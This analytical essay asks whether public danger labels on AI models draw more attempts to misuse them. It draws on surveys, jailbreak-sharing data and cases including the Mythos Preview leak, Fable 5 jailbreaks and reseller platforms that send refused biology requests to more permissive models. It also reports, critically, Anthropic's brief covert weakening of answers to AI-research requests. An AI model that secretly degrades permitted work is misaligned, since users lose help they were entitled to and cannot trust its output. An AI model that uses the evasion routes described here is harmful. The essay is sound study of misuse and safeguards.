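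A commenter, woodruffw, disagreed in a Hacker News discussion of the announcement, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025). A small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten security-relevant changes in 90 days. Someone who knows a fix is coming can probably spot it at once and try to build an attack before users update. The notice contains no technical clues, but attackers can learn from it where and when to look, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

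Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that notices that don't indicate severity could cause unnecessary public panic. He added that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in its competitors' products.

Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, showed the trial still running on November 3, 2026. For flaws reported in 2026, it listed 44 open cases within the deadline, 57 closed cases and 6 overdue ones. Vendors had dealt with half of the closed cases within 42 days. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones, so the policy exposes Google's delays as well as its competitors'.

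Project Zero ran the trial to get fixes onto people's devices sooner, but the tracker gives a date for the first protected device in only 11 of the 57 closed cases, and it doesn't record attacks. Willis promised to share findings, but Project Zero doesn't appear to have published an evaluation yet.

Attacks that follow these notices would be hard for outsiders to count. Many of the flaws are in code that phones and computers use to open images or sound files, and attackers can study that code on their own machines without sending traffic that a company like GreyNoise would see. So although these notices resemble danger labels more than any other practice in software security does, there is no evidence yet on whether they increase attacks.

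### Why a model isn't like a piece of software

A patch removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, whereas safeguards only restrict access to a dangerous capability that the model still has. Attackers lose interest in a software flaw as users install the patch, because fewer targets are worth attacking. An AI capability doesn't lose its value in this way, so people have a reason to keep trying to elicit it as long as they think the safeguards might fail. The slightly lower total number of attacks that Ransbotham and Mitra found after immediate disclosure may therefore have no equivalent in AI.

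Kaminsky's flaw is again the closest case, because its patch didn't remove the underlying weakness either. To forge a reply, an attacker had to guess a number, and the patch cut the odds of guessing correctly from one in about 65,000 to as little as one in two billion. Edge reported that a programmer with a very fast local connection still got a false address into a patched server in under ten hours. Safeguards on a model similarly increase the number of tries an attacker is likely to need. That stops people who give up after a few refusals, but it protects less against someone who can automate the attempts without the developer noticing.

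An individual jailbreak is more like a software flaw than the capability is, because the developer can block it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the fix reaches every user at once. By contrast, four months after Kaminsky's announcement, administrators still hadn't installed the patch on more than a million servers. If people have downloaded the model's weights, however, the developer can't make them install a fix.

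Warnings also help defenders less when there is no patch. A company that learns of a DNS flaw can update its servers that afternoon. If it hears that a model is good at finding flaws in networks, it can at least check its own network more carefully. A member of the public who reads that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon can do almost nothing. The precautions that reduce attacks after a software warning would be much weaker there, but the warning would still reach would-be attackers.

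The attack counts also leave out most people who are merely curious, since the counts mostly cover people and programs that attack other people's computers. A hobbyist who reads about a software flaw can try it on a computer at home, where no decoy or antivirus company will record the attempt as an attack. Someone curious about a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send the developer a request, and that request counts as an elicitation attempt. A danger label could therefore attract many curious users to a model even if the equivalent software warning hardly changed the number of attacks.

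## What users do when a model refuses, and who tries to get round it

A headline about a dangerous capability may prompt someone to send a model one request. If the model refuses, they can give up, try again or look elsewhere, and the number of attempts depends on which they do.

### A survey of British users

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed ordinary users about this in June and July 2024. They screened 3,270 UK adults, closely matching the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that just over a third used a chatbot at least once a week. They analysed answers from 906 of these regular users. People may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term, so the questionnaire approached the subject in steps.

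| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has a chatbot ever refused to do a task? | Never 483, once 186, several times 165 |
| Have you tried to make it produce something it refused at first? | Never 107, once 114, several times 117 |
| Why? (more than one answer possible) | To explore its limits 129, for fun 121, to get specific information 120 |

Of the 906 people, 231, or about a quarter, had tried to get something that a chatbot first refused. They make up 68% of the 338 people who answered the second question, which Grosse and Ebert put only to people who had met a refusal. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the refusals themselves made people want to get round them, especially as people who enjoy testing limits meet more refusals to begin with.

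In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 like to test a chatbot. All 100 eventually meet a refusal and try to get round it. Of the other 900, 90 meet a refusal by accident and drop the subject. A survey would show that 100 of the 190 people who had met a refusal, or 53%, had tried to get round it, although no refusal had changed what anybody wanted.

The survey also measured whether people had ever tried to get round a refusal, not how often a refusal leads to another try. Someone who met fifty refusals and pushed back once is counted the same as someone who met one and pushed back. The survey may miss people who start with a jailbreak somebody else wrote, since they might never see a refusal.

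Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking broadly, as trying to overcome a system's built-in limits. One participant had wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another insisted that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Neither was trying to elicit a dangerous capability, and Grosse and Ebert didn't ask what the others had requested. The survey therefore supports the claim that a quarter of regular users had argued with a refusal or tried to get past it, but not that a quarter had sought help with anything dangerous.

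The three motives were about equally common, and many people had more than one. The paper says 191 people had a single motive, but its other totals only add up if 126 people named one, 65 named two and 38 named all three. By the same arithmetic, 111 of the 231 did not say they wanted the information. For them the refusal may have been part of the attraction, since it gave them a limit to explore. None of the three motives people could choose from was malicious, and anyone who meant harm was unlikely to volunteer it.

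About 32% of the men in the sample had tried, compared with 16% of the women, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert tested characteristics such as age and technical knowledge together, none reliably predicted who would try.

### Which refusals people dislike

Several researchers have compared ways of refusing or correcting a user, and they mostly find that users dislike bluntness. They measured how people felt about a reply, or which of two replies they preferred, but none counted later attempts to get round a refusal.

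Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 Americans, who each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Before each exchange, participants read a question and a motive they were to imagine having for asking it. Someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The chatbot then answered in full, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered a safer topic, or gave general information that nobody could act on, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance.

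Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they were imagining. Flat refusals got the worst ratings, particularly for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, and partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much. People playing malicious users reacted more negatively to a refusal than people playing harmless ones. However, people with real malicious motives may react differently, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character.

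People with real questions dislike refusals too. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as being unable to look up current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%.

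Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so the gap between 16% and 8% may reflect resentment of a moral judgment, as reactance theory would predict. It may also reflect how easily users can see the reason for a refusal. Most would understand why a model doesn't know today's gold price, but a user lectured for a dark joke may not see what was wrong with it. Ethical refusals did better when the question was plainly sensitive, and when the reply was longer and addressed what the user had asked.

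Pasch left out about 7,500 multi-turn comparisons, partly because later turns might include jailbreaking. This made the votes easier to interpret but removed the evidence about what users did next.

Reactance is hard to infer from votes. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured it in 158 Americans, who pretended to tell a chatbot about a plan such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. The chatbot corrected them bluntly, politely, or with a staged slip of the tongue. On a scale from 1 to 7, blunt advice scored 2.45 for anger and 2.75 for a felt threat to freedom, while polite advice scored 1.73 and 2.00. People also found the polite version more persuasive, though rather dull. The differences were clear, but even the average scores for blunt advice were well below the middle of the scale. A refusal could provoke more reactance, because it withholds what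 the user asked for, whereas this chatbot only gave advice that people could ignore.

Cox and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and colleagues that comes closer to counting attempts, though it looked at how people refuse requests from friends, not at how chatbots refuse users. Softer refusals, with words such as "could" and "should", seemed more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. If users treat chatbots the same way, a developer could make its refusals more pleasant without reducing the number of attempts.

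Softer wording might even increase attempts to get round a refusal. In the speed-limit experiment by Laurin and colleagues, people resisted a rule more when it looked as if it might not take effect, and a hedged refusal may sound open to negotiation. A flat refusal annoys more people but sounds final. Partial compliance could either reduce or increase attempts, since a user with half an answer needs the rest less but also has something to build on. Satisfaction ratings can't show which of these effects is larger.

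### The message after the refusal

Interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) give some idea of what users do after a chatbot refuses in a conversation about mental health. Some came to accept the refusals, and one decided that "it's just a machine trying to be safe". Others stopped using the chatbot, and one moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, a harmless form of displacement.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops. The effect on the number of attempts therefore depends on how often each happens. Both papers also deal with emotionally sensitive conversations, where a refusal can feel like a personal rejection. Somebody testing what a model knows about explosives may behave quite differently.

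Grosse and Ebert suggest using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, to complement surveys like theirs. A researcher could find the refusals and count how often the user's next message changed the subject, clarified a harmless request or asked for the same restricted thing in other words. The logs would miss anyone who moved to another company's chatbot. A high rate of second tries also wouldn't prove that refusals cause them, because models refuse the requests that determined people are most likely to make.

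Randomly varying the wording would avoid that last problem. If 30% of users tried again after one wording and 25% after another, a developer would need about 1,250 people in each group to detect the difference, far fewer than an experiment on danger labels would need.

### People who share jailbreaks

Some people go further than rewording a request and publish jailbreaks for others to copy. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. People had shared these prompts between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and December 2023. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, largely from users' tags.

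At least 803 accounts shared these jailbreaks. Of those, 632 shared only one, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account shared 36 over about eight months. The average reaction to a warning could easily hide how this small, persistent group responds.

Shen and colleagues also found 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similarly worded prompts rather than people. An algorithm sorted the prompts by comparing their text. Nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt the jailbreaks that work, and that the rest soon disappear. Attacks on software flaws follow much the same pattern.

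In the first months people shared jailbreaks mainly on Reddit and Discord, but from September 2023 prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three-quarters of them. Users no longer had to join a forum to find one. Some Discord users asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, so that developers wouldn't notice. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Any count of public jailbreaks will miss those that people keep private.

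These figures also leave out everyone who used a jailbreak without publishing one. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, and 183 accounts posted jailbreaks there, equal to 1.4% of the membership. These counts don't show how many of the other members copied a prompt and how many only read the discussion.

People were sharing jailbreaks well before developers began announcing that their models had crossed capability thresholds, so people evidently try to jailbreak models without a danger label to prompt them. The models they targeted suggest that easy access mattered a great deal. FlowGPT, the website that supplied the most jailbreaks, required contributors to state which model a prompt was for. About 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, which anyone could use for free, and under 3% were for the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also had many more users, so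 these figures don't show that individual GPT-4 users were less inclined to jailbreak it.

Copied jailbreaks have probably become less effective since then. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of which used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. A casual user who could only copy jailbreaks would have failed with those requests, but would still have added to the number of attempts.

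### Play, status, research and money

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed people who attack language models, and Grosse and Ebert cite their work as evidence that some people do it for fun. These people treat a safeguard as a puzzle and may have no use for the answer they get by solving it. A danger label might make the puzzle better known. People who attack models for fun add to the number of attempts but add very little to the harm, unless they publish what worked.

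Status gives people a reason to publish jailbreaks. Users of JailbreakChat, one of the websites in Shen and colleagues' data, voted on how well each jailbreak worked, and comments elsewhere often discussed whether a prompt was good. Contributors could earn a reputation this way. The most impressive target is presumably a model that its own developer calls dangerous and has worked to protect, so a label should appeal more to status seekers than to people who only want a particular answer. But the evidence that status motivates many people is indirect. Shen and colleagues didn't ask contributors about their motives, and an account that shares one jailbreak and never returns gains little reputation.

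Researchers are few but can make many attempts. Shen and colleagues put together 107,250 test requests to measure how well the jailbreaks worked on six models. The 231 people in the British survey would each have had to make about 464 attempts to match that. A developer could easily mistake such traffic from a university experiment for widespread misuse. Danger labels probably attract researchers, because they will want to check a company's claims about its own model.

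Automation makes the number of attempts an even less reliable measure of how many people are trying. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and started again whenever a safeguard blocked it. One person running a program like that could make more attempts than hundreds of curious newspaper readers.

Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get past Fable 5's safeguards, because the model's help would be valuable to them. They have little interest in the challenge and will presumably use whichever model gives the best results for the least effort. They can learn from a danger label that a model is unusually good at hacking, but if the label also leads them to believe that its safeguards are strong, they may choose a weaker model without safeguards.

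### Attempts that developers ask for

Developers sometimes invite the public to attack their safeguards. Anthropic did so in February 2025 with an online demonstration of its safety classifiers. Before launching Fable 5, it also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short separate test. If participants sent one request every two minutes, 1,000 hours would amount to 30,000 attempts.

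A jailbreaking challenge removes most of what normally deters people from trying to get round a model's refusals. Participants have the organiser's permission, so they needn't worry about losing their accounts or getting into trouble, and there may be a prize. A large turnout is therefore poor evidence that danger labels provoke attempts, even when the developer's invitation describes the danger.

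Participants' behaviour after the challenge would be more informative. Some may have satisfied their curiosity, but others may have learned a skill they want to keep using. A developer could compare participants' attempts on its ordinary models, before and after the challenge, with those of applicants who didn't get a place. If it chose participants by lottery, this would be a randomised experiment.

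### Limits that users could not see

Users can only react to a restriction they notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it told users whenever a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still answered requests for help with developing frontier language models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful. Willison (2026) quotes the company's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

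The purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break the terms. It later explained that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and can also cover a narrower set of requests, which let it release the model sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

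Saying nothing about a limit has an advantage if the aim is to keep attempts down. Users who don't know they have met a limit won't resent it or treat it as a puzzle to solve. They may decide the model isn't very good at the task and give up.

But Anthropic had disclosed the limit on Claude Fable 5 in the model's 319-page system card, and within hours people were protesting about it online (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its top model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify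 monopolistic behaviour.

Ball's complaint matters for danger labels because people have less reason to believe a developer's warnings if they think it restricts its models for commercial reasons. A warning that nobody believes can still attract attention, but it will deter few people.

Not all critics objected to the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right to refuse this kind of help and calls only the concealment a serious mistake. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

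Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology. It told Goldman that the change might mean more false alarms for users while it refined the classifiers.

Once users know that a model sometimes gives deliberately weakened answers, any disappointing answer can look like sabotage, even if no safeguard affected it. The people best able to confirm their suspicions are experts who can compare the answer with another model's, and in this case they were also the people Anthropic wanted to restrict. The hidden limit applied to three requests in every 10,000 but became a news story, roughly as research on the Streisand effect would predict when a restriction has sympathetic and vocal victims.

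Zheng and colleagues' best-liked refusal, partial compliance, has a similar weakness. They define it as a deliberately vague answer that looks cooperative and contains no explicit refusal. Participants rated it in a single exchange, so the experiment didn't test how they would feel if they later learned that the model had been refusing. A visible fallback to a weaker model gives the user both an answer and a notice, which keeps some of the benefit without the concealment. That may be enough for someone who just wants to get on with their work, but the notice also confirms to anyone trying to beat the safeguard that they have found it.

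Anthropic restricted the same kind of request on the same model, first silently and then openly, but this change is a poor test of whether hidden limits lead to fewer attempts. The silent period lasted about two days, much of it during a public row, and Anthropic changed the classifiers and the replies along with the visibility. It also suspended access to the model for a time afterwards. A count of flagged requests would be misleading too, because users who see a notice may reword the request and trigger the classifier again, while those who see nothing may ask only once. Counting how many people retried a request, and how many times, would help show whether more people were trying to get round the limit or a few were retrying because they had noticed it.

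## What happened when developers called their models dangerous

Developers have been labelling models as dangerous since 2019, and each label was an unplanned experiment. None had a proper comparison group, but we can still look at what the developer said and compare what people then tried to do with what they probably would have done otherwise.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text. The company published a small version and withheld the full one, citing possible malicious uses such as misleading news articles and spam. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

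GPT-2 didn't refuse requests, so nobody needed to jailbreak it. People who wanted the withheld version had to wait or build their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made a copy, but he decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They called their announcement "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", which suggests that the restriction was part of the appeal.

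OpenAI also looked for people who wanted to misuse the model. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) reported that people had discussed misuse on public forums, but found no sign that anyone had acted on it. The discussion, which they attributed to press coverage of the first announcement, had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. The label therefore seems to have interested some ill-intentioned people for a few weeks. A ban on social media brings a similar short burst of attention. This monitoring would have missed a competent group, which would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum.

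Without the label, GPT-2 would have made fewer headlines, and nobody would have had a reason to copy it. But OpenAI would presumably have published the full version in February, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could have started that day. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

### The first biological safeguards

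On May 22, 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, mainly to stop it from helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out. In June, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach the High threshold in biology. In July, also as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, as the first model to reach that threshold.

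Both companies offered outsiders up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, so they had asked for some of the attempts that followed. Outsiders learned much less about the other attempts. Anthropic published case studies of possible biological misuse only in September 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and wrote that to its knowledge no company had done so before. OpenAI gave its warning a month before it released ChatGPT agent, so the label was public before the model was available, which allowed the same kind of test as Astra's timetable.

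Anthropic's launch included something close to a comparison group. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper and somewhat weaker model, on the same day as Opus 4 but without the stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had been using Sonnet 4 to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. After Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, another of its weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

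Anthropic attributes the user's choice of two weaker models to the classifiers on its stronger models, which it says would have blocked this work. Price could also explain the choice, since both cost far less than Opus. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. One user is weak evidence, but someone drawn by the label would have chosen Opus, and this user acted more like someone who wanted to get on with a project.

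### A private group with access to Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview came with a much more alarming label. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could secure their software first.

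A handful of people in a private online forum got access to the model the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later and reported that they had used it regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group located the model partly from information hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

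The group was already hunting for unreleased models before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the case is weaker evidence of a forbidden-fruit effect than it first appears. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune had reported the model's existence before the announcement, after Anthropic exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database. The group would probably have gone after Mythos whatever Anthropic called it. April 7 was also the day Anthropic's partners received the model, so the new access could explain the timing as well as the label could.

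David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. For example, if 2,000 people had access and each had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. A determined group needs only one such person, so a withheld model can attract very few attempts and still leak.

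Criminals have also gone after withheld models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was a pre-release Claude model, which it tried to reach in more than a dozen ways without success. Anthropic doesn't name the model or date the attempts, so they may have nothing to do with the Mythos label. The group put a lot of work into getting an unreleased model even though it could already use released ones on stolen accounts, which suggests that people who want the best available tool for profit won't necessarily settle for one that is easier to get.

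### Fable 5 and its suspension

Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fortune's report, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), included a picture captioned "Anthropic initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Anthropic was calmer in its own announcement but warned that, without safeguards, people could cause serious damage with the model's cyber abilities. The label and the model reached the public on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects.

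The clearest count of attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 covers only attempts that Anthropic invited, in a bug bounty before the launch. SC Media reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 100 per hour of work, and found two jailbreaks for specific tasks.

After the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content from it.

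Researchers at Amazon had more success. They got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. After hearing about their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the company's claim that a new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases.

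The Amazon researchers would probably have tested the model even if it had not been labelled dangerous, since their company works with Anthropic on security and had good reason to check a product this capable. The label may have had more effect on the government. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings with weaker models, all eight that it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code, yet nobody had ordered those models off the market. A jailbreak that would have gone almost unnoticed on an ordinary model became a national security matter on one with a reputation for being dangerous. Anthropic published its draft severity scale after this episode.

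The suspension was a better natural experiment than the launch. For more than two weeks, Fable 5 was in the news as a model that had worried the US government, and nobody could use it. If people tried harder to elicit hacking help from Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in those weeks, the publicity may have drawn them, or they may have been Fable users looking for the nearest substitute. Hourly request records, which Anthropic and OpenAI should both have, might distinguish these explanations, because Fable users would have arrived as soon as the model went offline, while people drawn by the publicity would have arrived after news reports appeared.

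### Misuse of the models without the strongest warnings

Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included spies, criminals, propagandists and political activists. Anthropic found that they used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse case that involved Fable or Mythos was one of illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission.

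So the models with the most alarming labels had almost none of the misuse. The labels or safeguards may have deterred people, or driven them to other models. Misusers may also have had too little time with Fable 5, or Anthropic may have failed to notice them.

Lack of time explains a lot. Only vetted organisations could get Mythos, and Fable 5 was on sale for about 65 of the 274 days that the report covers. Anthropic observed a network of fake dating apps in April, for example, before Fable 5 existed. Suppose that 30 cases were spread evenly over the whole period, and that misusers did a fifth of their work on Fable 5 whenever they could get it. The chance that a given case involved Fable 5 would be 0.24 × 0.2, or about 5%. The chance that none of the 30 did would be

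(1 − 0.048)^30 ≈ 0.23

With these invented but plausible numbers, Anthropic would have had almost a one in four chance of finding no cases on Fable 5 even if the label had no effect.

Price may also have limited access, since Fable 5 was Anthropic's most expensive general model. But many of the attackers didn't pay. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen API keys, the codes that let programs use a model and charge the use to a customer's account.

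The distillation cases also suggest that availability affects which models companies target. Anthropic identified campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies, some involving millions of requests. All of them targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos. Mythos would be of little use to a company that needs millions of answers, because the company would have to break into it first.

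Missed detection is harder to assess, because Anthropic can only report the misuse it finds. It chose these cases because they were notable or new, not as a representative sample. Some of the people in them were good at hiding, such as a weapons team in Yemen that split its work on guidance software across many sessions so that no single session revealed what it was building. Anthropic also needs time to investigate, so misuse of Fable 5 in late August might not have made it into a report published in September. The private forum group had used Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg reported it, and had evidently kept its access until then, although Anthropic was already investigating a report of unauthorised access.

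Anthropic may miss less malicious activity on Fable 5 than on its older models, though. *Behold Mythos!* notes that the company keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which helps it spot such activity. Some of the biologists in the threat report reached older Claude models through a service that stored no data. People with something to hide might avoid Fable 5 because of the data retention, even if they had never read a warning about the model.

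The exception in the threat report is also the best evidence of displacement. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, wanted to train its next model on leading American models' answers to hacking problems. It began with Fable 5, but the safeguards spoiled the answers and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

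Opus 4.6 was a reasonable substitute. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, describes the model as a notable jump in cyber capability when it came out in February 2026. The older models also seem to have been much easier to misuse. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% of those on Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Someone facing similar odds would need about ten times as many attempts to get one success from Fable 5, so Opus would be the sensible choice unless Fable 5's answer was worth ten times as much.

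Zhipu's employees reacted to the safeguards rather than the label. They had gone to Fable 5 for the ability that Anthropic warned about, so the warning didn't deter them and may have led them to the model. But they are unusual, because few misusers have a professional team that can test several models and compare the results.

The threat report contains no direct evidence that a warning deterred anybody, partly because people who read a warning and give up leave no trace. Warnings have probably put off some casual users, but the report covers only persistent groups with a purpose. When Anthropic banned such groups, several carried on. Alibaba, which ran the largest distillation campaign, quickly moved its traffic to a second set of fraudulent accounts.

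Fable 5's clean record is probably due mostly to its short time on sale, though the safeguards account for at least one clear case. Weekly counts of flagged requests before and after each label would allow a much firmer answer. Anthropic instead published case studies, which describe what determined people did but not how many others tried.

People also misused Claude in areas that the Mythos and Fable warnings didn't cover. Anthropic's cases include a team in Russia that built software for attack drones and an advertising agency in France that ran about 70 fake news websites, and neither needed a warning to see that a model could be useful for this.

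### Biologists who took their requests elsewhere

The threat report's biological section has five cases. Anthropic doesn't name the institutions, countries or most of the biological agents, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Most were doing research that could help develop a treatment or a vaccine as well as a weapon.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic investigated and found that the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers knew that their customers disliked refusals, so they had built in a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a model from one of Anthropic's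 competitors.

Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models. Before each new version went live, an automatic test checked that the platform sent a request to another model if Claude would normally refuse it.

This deliberately displaces requests, which could badly mislead anyone who counts attempts. Anthropic would have seen fewer forbidden biology requests after the change, even though the scientists wanted the same things as before. Most of them may not have known that Claude would have refused.

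Other companies' use of Claude also makes Anthropic's records harder to interpret. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown those customers Claude's answers as its own model's. DeepSeek did something similar. So a user who left Claude for a Chinese model with fewer restrictions may have had their request sent to Claude anyway, and Anthropic's records would not have linked it to that user.

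In the remaining three cases, the scientists hardly had to get round any safeguards. A customer of another covert reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the research was about weakening a virus. Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's next most capable model on the day Fable 5 launched, so Opus 5 must have come out later. The customer or the reseller therefore chose Opus 5 when Fable 5 was probably also on sale. The other two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins. The classifier largely didn't hinder them because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and this was expert work on new compounds.

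These people had reason to use American models whether or not they had read a danger label. They wanted help with applications, data and drafts, as most scientists do, and the models were good at it. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If people like this make a large share of the biological requests that worry developers, labels can't raise or lower the total much.

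Anthropic concludes that the safest way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for verified users. That conclusion is convenient for a company that already runs such programmes, but the cases support it, because a classifier that checks one request at a time could not have identified these scientists' purposes from the text.

### Attackers with cheap open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers make similar choices. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers use frameworks, which are programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security teams originally used these frameworks to test their own defences. The attackers combine them with either a cheap, capable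 open model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, or a commercial model accessed through an illegal reseller.

The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that the attackers didn't exploit any new kinds of weakness. The frameworks were fast, thorough and cheap, but they were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. An attacker who works this way doesn't need a model that can discover unknown flaws in a well-defended system.

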